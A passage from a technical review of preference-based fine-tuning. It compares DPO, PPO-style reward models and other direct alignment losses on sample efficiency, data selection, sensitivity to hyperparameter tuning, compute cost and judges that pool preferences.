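Shi and colleagues also measured sample efficiency, which few fine-tuning studies do. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, labeled either by which response was better overall or by which was safer. With both kinds of label, the reward model ordered responses more accurately than DPO's induced reward when comparisons were scarce.

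This result supports two-stage training for small datasets, but it does not confirm the theorem's explanation, because the experiment used an ordinary reward model rather than one that exploits sparsity. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which may suit one better. With 9,000 labels in the safety version, the reward model trained for six epochs instead of three. The test also does not show whether the final policy would be better.

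Other experiments keep the training method fixed and change how the data is chosen. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses a model already trained with DPO to find pairs whose two responses have similar induced rewards. Training on the selected 10% of the data beat training on all of it in 88% of the DPO comparisons and more than 67.5% of the reward-model comparisons. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the prompts on which a reward model's preferences between responses vary most. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this produced a better final model than training on the full dataset, using less than a sixth as many pairs. The model trained on the full dataset performed best after about 64% of the data.

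These results cast some doubt on the idea that discarding data always hurts learning. But the two selection rules seem to favour opposite kinds of data, since the first selects close pairs and the second selects prompts with clear preferences. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding overtraining. Both rules also rely on a model that needed its own preference labels, which a fair budget would include. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection of pairs for online DPO and concludes that random selection is hard to beat.

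None of these studies varies the number of labels from people with different tastes, so they cannot show how many labels a method consistent for average reward needs to outperform pooled DPO.

### Whether differences between losses survive tuning

A new loss can appear better than DPO only because its developers tuned it more carefully. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight direct losses over the same grid of at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they separately push the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down.

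On a simple summarisation task with Llama-3.2-3B, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. With 500 test examples, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences among the first seven could easily be due to chance.

Larger differences appeared with Llama-3.1-8B, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

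| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

The 95% intervals extend about 1.5 to 2 points in each direction, so the differences among pairwise losses are unconvincing, but as a group they do better than the pointwise losses. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest gap on every metric for the 8B model. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, while results for the 3B model were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a network's capacity on changing the average score for each prompt, which does not affect the order of the responses.

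DPO and IPO have nearly the same benchmark score, even though IPO is inconsistent for the optimal policy under the Bradley-Terry model. If a share $\eta$ of people prefer response A to response B, minimising the DPO loss gives an induced reward difference equal to the log-odds, $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, while minimising the IPO loss gives $\eta-\tfrac12$. For shares of 60% and 90%, DPO converges to 0.405 and 2.197, and IPO converges to 0.1 and 0.4. One likely reason for the similar scores is that both losses order a single pair correctly, and tuning $\beta$ can compensate for much of the difference in scale.

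Tuning had larger effects. Adding and tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on the summarisation task by 43 points. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), changing one hyperparameter raised the same method's win rate from 2.4% to 23.5% on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare responses to everyday instructions. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that good settings do not transfer reliably between datasets or model sizes, and that validation loss is a poor guide for choosing them. A researcher who reuses DPO's standard settings but tunes a new method could therefore find an advantage that comes from the tuning rather than the new loss.

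*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 DPO variants on models with 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each variant. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. The study estimates that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about 1 point, the type of training by about 10 and model size by about 50. Rankings also changed between tasks. SimPO came last on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but second on another task.

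This is good evidence against large general differences between losses, but weaker evidence against small ones. With five seeds and such a strict test, a difference must be about 2.7 times the standard deviation between seeds to count as significant. The losses tested also all learn from the same pooled comparisons, so a loss with a different target and extra information about annotators could still make a larger difference when people disagree.

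### New responses, computing costs and current practice

If PPO outperforms DPO trained on a fixed dataset, the reason may be the responses PPO generates during training rather than its separate reward model. A fairer test would also train DPO on new pairs labelled by the same reward model.

Whether this advantage is unfair depends on the budget. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that generating extra responses is relatively cheap, while human labels are expensive. A reward model can score any number of new responses without more human labels, so this is a real benefit of two-stage training for a developer with few labels. It may not be worth the extra computation for a developer with little computing power. PPO usually uses four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that predicts future reward. Modified direct losses can also need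 much more memory. On most of the GPUs in Gopalan and colleagues' 8B runs, AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that practitioners typically use DPO with clean data to refine models that are already aligned. It describes DPO's sensitivity to noisy labels as the main barrier to replacing PPO on large, noisy datasets. Developers may choose a method for its cost or convenience, so their choice is weak evidence of which method needs fewer labels.

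### Judges that pool preferences

Most of these experiments cannot detect progress towards higher average reward, because the labels or the judges already pool people's preferences. In the earlier example, where A wins 62% of pooled comparisons but B has the higher average reward, a judge that reproduces the pooled preferences would give a method a lower score for correctly switching from A to B.

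*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* finds that the choice of judge has limited influence on how DPO settings rank. That makes the results more reliable as measures of what these judges prefer. But judges trained on similar pooled data could share a bias, so their agreement does not show that they measure average reward.

The training data have a similar limitation. UltraFeedback, which Gopalan and colleagues, Mohri and Zhong, and Gorbatovski and colleagues all use, contains feedback from AI models, and each MMLU-Pro question has one correct answer. These datasets can show whether a loss makes good use of a network when there is one standard to learn, but they don't record how different groups of people disagree. Shirali and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the rewards themselves, though preferences about length are much simpler than most real disagreements.
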